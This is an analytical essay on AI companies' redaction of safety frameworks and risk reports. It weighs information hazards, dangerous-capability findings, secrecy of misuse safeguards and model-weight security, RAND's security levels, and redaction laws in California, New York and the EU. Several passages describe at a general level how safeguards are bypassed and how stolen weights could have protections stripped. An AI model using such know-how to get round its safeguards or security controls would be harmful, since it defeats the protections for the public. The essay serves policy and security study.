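# The information-hazard and security case for keeping parts of AI safety frameworks confidential

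## What AI companies withhold, and on what grounds

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents on how they manage severe risks, such as the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, but they withhold some of the material. One reason is that publishing it could cause harm. An attacker who knows how a protection works may find a way around it, and a detailed account of a model's dangerous capabilities may help someone who wants to misuse them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of risk an *information hazard*, meaning a risk that the spread of true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Advocates of greater transparency respond that outsiders cannot check a company's safety claims without the evidence behind them, and that companies also have commercial motives for secrecy.

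Most of the argument concerns two types of document. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A *risk report* is a periodic document in which a company applies its framework to its current models and states how much risk remains. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Each report must cover the ways a model might cause a catastrophe, the test results, the protections in place, and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining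 risk. In the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the part on misaligned models alone takes up more than sixty pages.

### Four kinds of content

Companies publish most of the policy text, which covers risk thresholds, when tests happen and who makes decisions. Anthropic's policy is on its website with a log of every version since 2023, although the company publishes the accompanying roadmap of safety goals only in redacted form. The dispute is therefore mainly about the other three kinds of content.

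*Dangerous-capability findings* are test results on whether a model could help someone do grave harm. A company can choose how much detail to disclose. For example, it can announce that a model would significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, but withhold the test questions and the model's answers.

*Safeguards* are the measures that stop users from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the public version of an internal document that has more detail on proprietary matters, preliminary analyses, and "information that could enable threat actors". Companies also sometimes publish unflattering facts about their safeguards. Citing the company's own risk report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133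 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap after it had ended, when the news was much less useful to anyone hoping to exploit it.

*Security measures* protect the model from theft or tampering, by outsiders or by staff. The *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, most need protection because anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's restrictions. Disclosure is mixed here too. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* under version 3 of its policy includes an appendix on weight security that lists notable controls. The preceding appendix appears in the table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]".

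### The companies' own redaction clauses

Under section 3.5 of its policy, Anthropic may redact a risk report on these grounds:

- **Legal compliance**, which covers export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties.
- **Intellectual property**, including technical details of models and training methods, trade secrets and other confidential business information.
- **Public safety**, for information "that could be exploited to cause harm".
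- **Privacy** of individuals.

Anthropic says its reasons "include but are not limited to" those listed. Only the public safety ground rests on the information-hazard and security argument. The legal compliance ground can be partly self-imposed, because a company can choose to sign a contract with a confidentiality clause. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic's examples of redactions are training methods and the organisations it works with, neither of which would obviously help a terrorist.

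Anthropic says it "will disclose the existence of each redaction" in the public version of the report, but it only aims to give a brief justification, which it expects will often be very high-level. Readers can therefore see where material is missing but cannot judge how much it matters. Within the company, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report, and all regular-clearance staff receive a minimally redacted version. In some cases, the policy also calls for outside organisations to review the non-public material and report on it.

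OpenAI's clause is looser. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to publishing test results for major deployments, and information about safeguards for models above its "High" capability threshold. It reserved the right to redact or summarise these disclosures where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. It did not promise to mark each omission, and a summary, unlike a blacked-out paragraph, does not show where material was removed. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it would aim to inform the appropriate government authorities, subject to confidentiality and to considerations about proprietary and sensitive information.

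All three companies thus cite safety and commercial reasons together. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) also does so when it explains why the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work: "Some of it could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". The examples that follow, compute and training information, illustrate the commercial reason.

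### Whom disclosure would harm

The security ground concerns harm to third parties, whom an attacker could hurt with a bypassed filter, a stolen model or a dangerous recipe. The trade-secret ground concerns harm to the company, which would lose an advantage to a competitor. Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that a trade secret must actually be secret and must be commercially valuable because it is secret. Danger to the public is not part of the legal test. Training data, computing resources, research ideas and even knowledge of what does not work can all qualify as trade secrets.

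The difference affects how much weight a redaction deserves. Keeping the workings of a bioweapons filter secret may make the public safer, whereas protecting a company's lead over its rivals gives the public little direct benefit. Anthropic drew a similar line in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6. It removed any text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, but removed commercially sensitive text only where "any commensurate public benefit" could not justify disclosing it. Under that wording, public benefit can justify disclosing a trade secret but not text that would directly increase the risk of misuse.

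Some material falls under both the trade-secret and public-safety grounds. Theft of model weights would harm the company commercially and give the thief an unrestricted model, so both grounds apply to a description of how the company guards them. A case from November 2026 is harder to classify. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reads like a trade-secret ground, since a rival would gain at Anthropic's expense. Someone who thinks faster progress everywhere makes a catastrophe more likely could defend the redactions on public-safety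 grounds. But the harm would then come through other companies' ordinary research rather than an attacker, and a safety ground that broad would cover almost any useful technical detail.

### Redaction rules in California, New York and the EU

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary practices into legal duties, with rules on redaction. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The New York State Legislature's similar *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm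 Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, copies California's redaction clause almost word for word. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025.

| Rules | Permitted grounds | Duty to justify | Full version |
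|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | What is "necessary" to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law | Describe the character and justification of the redaction, as far as the concern behind it permits | Developer keeps the unredacted information for five years |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | The same | The same | The same; the state office in charge may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks |
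| EU Code of Practice | Keeping safety and security mitigations effective; protecting sensitive commercial information | None for the public summary | Signatories give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework, and the report on each model with only those redactions that national security law requires |

Under the European approach, by contrast, signatories must give the public only a summary, and only as far as one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, but the regulator sees nearly everything. California and New York entitle the public to the document itself, minus redactions, but their redaction clauses give no official a right to the missing passages. Developers do send both states confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models, normally every three months, though these contain less than the full text.

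Hattingh criticised this design in September 2025, when the New York and California rules were still bills, along with similar ones in Michigan and Illinois. Hattingh objected to the protection of trade secrets, not to redaction as such. A developer with a new and easily copied testing procedure could lawfully redact all of it, even if nobody could judge the model's risk without it. There was also no process for testing a doubtful claim of trade secrecy. Hattingh proposed an exception for information the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, and a procedure for the state to contest redactions. The exception would not cover security redactions, so a developer could still withhold the same passage by showing that publishing it was dangerous.

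The redaction clauses that California and New York enacted include neither repair. They still let companies redact trade secrets without weighing the public interest, so they allow more commercial secrecy than Anthropic's wording in its sabotage report. The draft of New York's law that Hattingh examined would have let the state's attorney general and its homeland security division request the unredacted framework. Contrary to Hattingh's advice, the New York State Legislature left that power out of the amended text.

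The criticism needs qualifying because the enacted clauses cover redactions that are necessary, whereas Hattingh described the bills as letting developers redact whatever they consider necessary. A court could examine whether a redaction was necessary. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for later ones, when a large developer fails to publish a compliant document. A framework with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant, and the five-year retention rule preserves the evidence. But the attorney general would still have to suspect the overreach without having seen the redacted text.

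### What a thin framework reveals

Redaction is only one reason a published framework may contain little. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on any criterion it did not mention, and vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for an older version of its policy, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. A company that matched the best score any of them achieved on each criterion would reach 54%.

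The researchers read only the frameworks, so they could not distinguish measures a company lacks from measures it has not disclosed. They concede that a company with strong internal practices and sparse documentation may score too low. Without independent audits, they write, outsiders cannot tell that company from one that does less. They respond that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score is a fair assessment of the framework, even if not of the company.

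The security argument can excuse low scores on some criteria more than on others. It has some force for controls against theft, where a company might reasonably disclose less than it actually does. It hardly applies to the study's worst gaps, since an attacker gains nothing from learning, for example, that a company has an internal auditor. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it will accept.

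The new redaction rules do not cover gaps of this sort either. California and New York require a developer to justify what it removes from a document, but both leave it considerable freedom over how much detail to write in the first place. A developer that promises to act "as appropriate" instead of setting out a procedure has nothing to redact, so it does not have to explain the missing detail.

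## Information hazards and findings about dangerous capabilities

Researchers and AI companies often discuss the risk of publishing findings about dangerous capabilities in terms from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Bostrom's definition of a hazard covers any true information whose spread "may" cause or enable harm.

The research group Convergence Analysis points out in an explainer that information can meet the definition of an information hazard even if nobody ever misuses it. The group advises against applying the label to all biological research, and suggests "potential information hazard" where no one has a specific reason to expect harm. Calling a test result an information hazard therefore does not settle whether to publish it.

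### Four hazards in a capability report

A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In a capability report, the nearest equivalent is a detailed test protocol, especially one that includes hazardous questions and the model's correct answers.

An *idea hazard* comes from spreading a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to copy it successfully. The bare news that a model gives real help with a weapon is an idea hazard, and companies already publish such news. Anthropic, for example, wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its model Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else".

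An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to especially potent ideas or data, even ones that are already known. Bostrom argues that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for the most effective one, so anything that narrows the search helps the adversary. A list of the steps where a model helps most would narrow it.

Bostrom defines an *enemy hazard* as the risk that a potential enemy obtains information and becomes more dangerous. A protocol, a headline result or a list of steps could each create this hazard if a would-be attacker read it. He defines a separate *intellectual property hazard* as the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's knowledge and gains on it commercially. A company that cites "information hazards" to justify a redaction could therefore mean danger to the public or to its own business.

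### The argument, premise by premise

The case for withholding part of a capability finding depends on four claims:

1. The passage contains information that an attacker could use.
2. Someone able and willing to attack does not already have it.
3. Publication would deliver it to that person, and withholding would keep it from them.
4. The added harm would exceed what defenders and the public would gain.

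If one of these is false for a given passage, the argument does not justify removing that passage.

Test scores usually contain little that an attacker could use. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared how well 57 biology novices did on eight sets of tasks with language models and with only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a virology test, novices with models scored 0.277, against 0.051 for novices without them and 0.222 for experts. An attacker learns from these figures that language models are good at virology questions, but gets none of the answers. The questions and correct answers are more dangerous, because they can contain the knowledge the test measures.

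The claim that attackers lack the information is easier to dispute. Much of the relevant biology is already public, including the genomes of many extremely dangerous pathogens. Bostrom answers that further discussion can still add risk by making an idea more prominent. Companies and governments have talked about AI and biological weapons for years, so one more statement that a model might help adds little attention. But a ranked list of the steps where it helps most would give an attacker information that the general publicity does not.

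Attackers can also learn what a model does by using it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. If safeguards are that easy to bypass, keeping a model's test results secret achieves little. But this argument against secrecy weakens as safeguards improve. Evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off for a test, and publishing a transcript from such a test could reveal answers that the public version of the model refuses to give.

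Publishing a test result may also do little for would-be attackers if they mostly lack practical skill rather than information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. A pooled analysis, done after the main results were in, suggested that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range (0.74 to 2.62) included no benefit.

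But the models in that trial date from mid-2025, and the participants were mostly undergraduates. Anthropic thinks that without safeguards, its later model Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Such actors could hire people with laboratory skills, so a detailed finding might be more useful to them.

Even if attackers lack the information, a redaction helps only if it keeps them from getting it. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. The memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Anthropic's commitment to disclose each redaction makes the company more accountable, but an attacker could also infer from a marked gap in a chapter on biology that the company found something worth hiding.

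The remaining claim, that the harm exceeds the benefit, requires a judgement about both. Zhang and colleagues called their own paper a potential attention hazard but argued that publishing it was justified because concealing the evidence would obscure a fast-changing risk and hold back governance, training and access controls. They published aggregate results and left out any operational detail that could help with misuse.

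### Bostrom's cautions about secrecy

Bostrom's paper catalogues ways in which true information can cause harm, but it explicitly leaves aside how common and serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits. A company can use it to identify a possible hazard, but not to show that the hazard outweighs the value of publishing.

Bostrom is also wary of secrecy as a remedy. In many cases, he writes, the best response to an information hazard is no response. Even after counting the hazards, the benefits of information may be so large that society invests too little in gathering and sharing it, and ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. When a response is needed, alternatives to suppression include putting less effort into discovering certain facts and presenting information in a safer format. When the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to publish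 more.

Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's essay "The Weapon of Openness". Kantrowitz argued that in a culture of secrecy, access to deeper secrets brings status, and that classified information is the main source of power for many insiders, so they unsurprisingly see publication as a threat to national security. He also argued that openness, at least in peacetime, makes a country militarily stronger even if its rivals do not reciprocate.

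Kantrowitz was writing about national security, not AI companies, and someone with a selfish reason for keeping a secret may still be right that revealing it is dangerous. But his argument gives outsiders a reason not to rely on an insider's word alone.

Bostrom's last caution is that norms of truth-seeking and truthful reporting, which are valuable and fragile, may erode if people allow themselves convenient exceptions. He calls this a *norm hazard* and suggests it may be the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness. A redaction in a safety report can therefore do harm beyond the loss of the missing passage, if readers and companies come to treat gaps as normal.

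### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

A dispute over two virology papers submitted to *Science* and *Nature* shows how hard these judgements are, even for experts who can see all the details. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made H5N1 bird flu, or a hybrid of it, spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person.

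The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board advised publishing the general conclusions, but without "the methodological and other details that could enable replication", according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The omitted details would have included the specific mutations. The government planned to share them securely with scientists who had a legitimate need. All 23 board members voted for the recommendation, as Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths*. The recommendation was not binding, but the journals and researchers agreed to it. *Science* agreed on condition that the government produce a written plan for sharing the details with responsible scientists.

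In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants to Geneva to read the full and redacted versions. The meeting's report, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), describes two problems with the plan. Nobody had a practical way to send the details to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. Some participants also thought that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out the redacted details, because the methods were not new. The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers, given how urgently public health officials needed the data.

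In March the board met again to consider revised manuscripts, along with new unpublished data and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority gave several reasons:

- The data were "not immediately enabling", since the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets.
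- Knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature.
- Withholding the data could damage the international cooperation on which preparation for a pandemic depends.

The six dissenters disagreed about the facts as well as how to weigh the risks and benefits. They thought Fouchier's data would be immediately useful to someone planning harm and that the modified virus appeared as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance could not detect a new strain in real time and strains in nature might evolve differently.

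One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had slanted the agenda and that the security briefing was among the most "useless" he had ever heard. An official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, rejected the charges and said that many members had found the briefing helpful, as CIDRAP News reported in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Osterholm directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP News. Because the briefing was classified, outsiders could not check which side was right about it.

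The board reversed itself partly because its view of the danger had changed. Ken Berns, a member, told Holtcamp that officials had also found they "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. Both sides of the board said such a mechanism was badly needed.

This does not show that partial redaction never works. The board voted on revised papers, not the ones it had wanted to redact. The majority also asked that Fouchier's paper leave out any additional information that would let someone build a highly lethal virus that spreads through the air between mammals. AI capability reports may also be easier to redact than the flu papers, because few people outside AI evaluation need hidden test questions for their work, whereas laboratories in many countries had a use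 for the mutation data.

The US government later put more emphasis on reviewing research before it began. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes a 2013 framework for funding this kind of flu research. One condition was that the researchers expected to share their results broadly.

### What evaluators publish about biology tests

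AI companies have tried to work out in advance which details to share. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts the contents of a biology evaluation by audience.

| Audience | What evaluators should generally share |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general methods, type of participants, models tested, harmless example tasks, main findings, results on public tests, limitations |
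| Trusted experts, other developers and government agencies | Full descriptions of how an attack might happen, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, techniques used to improve the model's performance |
| Only those responsible for managing the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, details of training data, private test sets |

The scheme is useful because it divides a finding into parts, most of which a company can publish safely. But when the evidence is unclear, its default is to withhold, whereas the default of the bird-flu board, NSABB, was to publish. The Frontier Model Forum recommends wider sharing only with high confidence that it will not create a hazard. NSABB supported unrestricted communication unless the information posed a significant near-term risk through direct misuse, or a risk too great for any benefit to justify. The Forum also cites proprietary concerns for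 some items, such as training data, so not every restriction in the scheme rests on public safety.

The right audience for an evaluation can depend on its result. According to the brief, if a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. This makes sense because such a result gives an attacker little to use, and outsiders need to check that the evaluators tried hard enough to find the capability. As a side effect, readers may infer a bad result from a company's silence.

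Anthropic's 2025 trial on acquiring biological weapons shows how much a company can disclose about a sensitive test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan, some with only the internet and others also with a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric. The Institute's summary describes the design but does not list the key steps that the rubric assessed. The Institute found no such trial for the six other companies it examined, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so at that time the lack of published trials was a larger gap than the unlisted steps.

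Later disclosures can be hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tabulates how much models have helped people in such tests. It gives a figure of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 but only verbal judgements, such as "modest", for some 2026 models. Readers cannot tell whether "modest" means more or less than 1.82 times.

Critics want enough detail to judge the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' reports with STREAM, a checklist for reporting evaluations, and argues that fuller public reporting would let more experts spot problems and suggest better methods. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, and that similar practices were common across the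 industry. Its criticism concerns benchmarks in general, and the obstacles it lists include proprietary methods, large computing budgets and model settings unavailable to the public, none of which is an information hazard.

Keeping test questions private also protects a test's accuracy, even when its subject is harmless. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those tests.

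General methods are much safer to publish than questions, and knowing them can change how readers interpret a result. Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit from language models, whereas Hong and colleagues found no significant one. Their published methods may explain the difference, since the first study used written and computer-based tasks and the second required people to work in a laboratory. Models also gave no advantage on one of Zhang's eight task sets. The researchers think this is because they had given all participants the key scientific paper. Without that detail, readers might conclude that the models were bad at the task.

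Some researchers avoid the conflict by testing people on harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers often rely on such substitutes because studying weapons directly, or publishing the results, could break national security laws or international treaties. Evaluators can describe a harmless task in full, but they have to estimate how well success at it predicts success with a weapon.

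## Does secrecy protect safeguards and model weights?

Companies also withhold details of their safeguards against misuse of their models and their security measures against theft. Publishing these details could create what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, because attackers could study a protection before trying to get past it. Computer security researchers have debated this kind of secrecy for decades, and most now distrust *security through obscurity*, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a protection works. How far their experience applies to AI depends on which details a company hides and how easily it could fix a weakness once someone found it.

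Theft of the model weights would also undo many of the safeguards, which are often part of the weights. A thief could remove these safeguards and distribute the altered model, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and the company could not take it back.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, sets out the security needed to stop different kinds of attacker from stealing weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six national security officials, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, RAND estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, and described a security level to match each class.

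| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

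RAND says companies are right to develop their own security plans because they hold important context that they cannot "effectively or responsibly communicate externally". But it also says a theft could harm people far outside the company, so one security team's idiosyncratic view could have wide consequences. Policymakers and other outsiders therefore need a shared understanding of how a company's measures translate into actual security.

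To help build that understanding, RAND published detailed lists of measures for all five levels. At SL3, for example, no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. RAND also suggests capping how much data researchers can take out of the system that holds the weights. With a cap of one gigabyte a month, a researcher would need more than 80 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND recommends a wide safety margin, since part of a model might also be useful. The cap still limits a thief who has read about it.

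At SL4, however, RAND advises companies to treat details of their weight-security systems as sensitive and avoid discussing them outside secure locations. It also recommends some monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. Secrecy is only one of many measures at this level. A company also needs four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

These recommendations rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND did not measure how much protection comes from hiding the details.

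RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published a preliminary design for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). They belong to a nonprofit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their design is meant to defend against attackers equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

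Even with such attackers in mind, Thiergart and colleagues openly describe the main parts of the system: a network with no outside connections, separate enclaves for the weights, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit is meant to prevent theft even if other measures fail. They also list unsolved problems, such as whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and ask readers for evidence and ideas. The security chiefs of several companies, including OpenAI, contributed to the work, though not all contributors necessarily endorse everything in it.

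The draft describes a general design, so an attacker would still have to find out how a particular company had built its version. Both documents therefore support publishing what good security requires, but not a detailed description of one company's defences.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic argument against relying on obscurity comes from military codes. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system should not need to be secret, and that it should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." Kerckhoffs's principle is still one of the main design principles of modern cryptography, according to *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (2023) in the Encyclopedia of Cryptography, Security and Privacy.

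The principle depends on the distinction between a cipher's design and its key. The design is the procedure for scrambling a message, and millions of users may share the same one. The key is a secret number that each user feeds into the procedure. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives a practical reason for keeping only the key secret: people can protect something small, but an enemy will sooner or later learn a large and complex design. A user can also replace a leaked key, whereas replacing a whole design is slow and expensive.

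Knowing the encryption procedure does not help an attacker guess a good key. A 128-bit key, the minimum RAND recommends for encrypting weights at SL1, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values.

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system's security should depend only on keeping its key secret, but it does not require publishing everything else. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that hiding the workings of a well-built system may make it harder to attack. They object to secrecy as the main protection because it is risky and can create a false sense of security, and they add that secrecy tends to weaken designs over time.

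Model weights resemble a key in that they must be kept from attackers, and keeping them secret is not security through obscurity. But a company cannot make stolen weights useless by issuing new ones, as it could with a password. Their size helps, since moving terabytes of data is easier to notice or prevent than copying a short key. The dispute about obscurity is over whether to keep the measures that guard the weights secret.

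### Which parts of a framework can be public

Applied to the contents of a safety framework or risk report, the distinction between designs and keys gives roughly this division:

| Content | Design or key? | Case for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Target security level | Design | Strong: it tells readers which attackers the company plans to resist |
| Types of safeguard, such as filters or account monitoring | Design | Strong: attackers can expect them anyway |
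| Network layout | Design, but slow to change | Weak: an attacker may gain more than the public |
| Exact filter thresholds | Closer to a key, since the company can change them | Weak: few readers need the numbers |
| Passwords and encryption keys | Key | None |
| Unpatched flaws | Neither | Weak until the people who can fix them have had time to do so |

The principle does not settle whether to publish a network's layout. A secure system should survive an attacker's discovery of its layout, but publishing it may still do more harm than good. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire's comparison of software code with land mines. Publishing code often helps defenders, because outsiders find flaws and programmers fix them. An army keeps the location of its land mines secret because it has little to learn from outsiders.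 Publishing a map of a company's network is more like publishing the location of the mines.

A filter threshold is the score at which a filter blocks a request. It is somewhat like a key, because a company can reset it after a leak. But if an attacker could defeat the filter just by knowing the threshold, the filter was already weak. RAND recommends a secret that is easier to replace, a private instruction placed before each user's prompt. The company changes this instruction occasionally and whenever somebody reveals it.

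Publishing a target security level also carries some risk. A company that admits it is aiming only for SL2 tells criminal groups and foreign governments that it does not expect to stop them. But customers and governments also need to know the target, and attackers still have to find a way in.

Anthropic's disclosures fit this division fairly well. It has published a list of notable weight-security controls, and it disclosed the gap in its biological-weapons filters only after the gap had closed.

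### Ideas that can leak in a conversation

Some of the material companies withhold describes how to build better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up work by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers algorithmic insights, which are techniques or know-how that make AI systems more efficient or capable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, identified 44 ways for an attacker to obtain insights, and described five security levels parallel to those for weights.

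Insights are harder to contain than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight may exist in code, documents and many researchers' heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people and systems hold the complete idea. At higher security levels, this could involve isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

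An insight that can be given away in a phone call can also be given away in a paragraph of a risk report, so redaction can help protect it. Kerckhoffs's principle is no objection, because it concerns the design of a security system, and the insight is the asset that the system protects. The protection may be brief, since some innovations give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks before others catch up.

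Keeping an insight from competitors does not necessarily make the public safer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should share, and they describe the effect of spreading general improvements in AI as highly contested. They worry more about insights that could help non-experts develop dangerous capabilities. A company that redacts an insight for public safety therefore needs a reason specific to that insight, and Anthropic's stated aim of not accelerating other developers is not enough by itself.

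### Lessons from computer security

Computer security researchers prefer openness for practical reasons. When more people can examine a system, they find more of its flaws, and other designers learn from the mistakes. Many companies now pay outsiders who report flaws. The US standards agency NIST chooses new cryptographic methods through public competitions in which entrants must fully describe their designs.

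Researchers usually wait before publishing a flaw they have found. Under *coordinated disclosure*, they tell the developer privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. Hall and colleagues regard this gradual approach as part of good transparency. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws promptly.

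Their main case study concerns "anonymised" data. Companies and public bodies released datasets, including Netflix viewing histories, believing that removing names protected the people in them. From the late 1990s onwards, researchers showed that they could identify some of those people. Experts had raised doubts much earlier, but organisations took the risk more seriously only after seeing the attacks work. This suggests that public demonstrations can change behaviour when private warnings do not. But it also supports some caution about publication, since nobody could take back the released data.

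Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) apply these lessons to AI in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested to guide the state's approach. They think companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially when other models have already shown the same risks. Specific vulnerabilities need more care, and the organisations that can fix them should be told before the details are published. The same flaw may affect models from several developers, so telling one company may not be enough.

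Bommasani and colleagues also want companies to be more open about how they protect weights, including whether they control access and look for insider threats. They believe the industry is still so far from the best possible trade-off between transparency and security that it could become more transparent with little or no loss of security. They write that computer security "strongly suggests" that obscurity "will not work for AI". This is an argument by analogy, and they offer no test of whether hiding the details of an AI safeguard reduces attacks.

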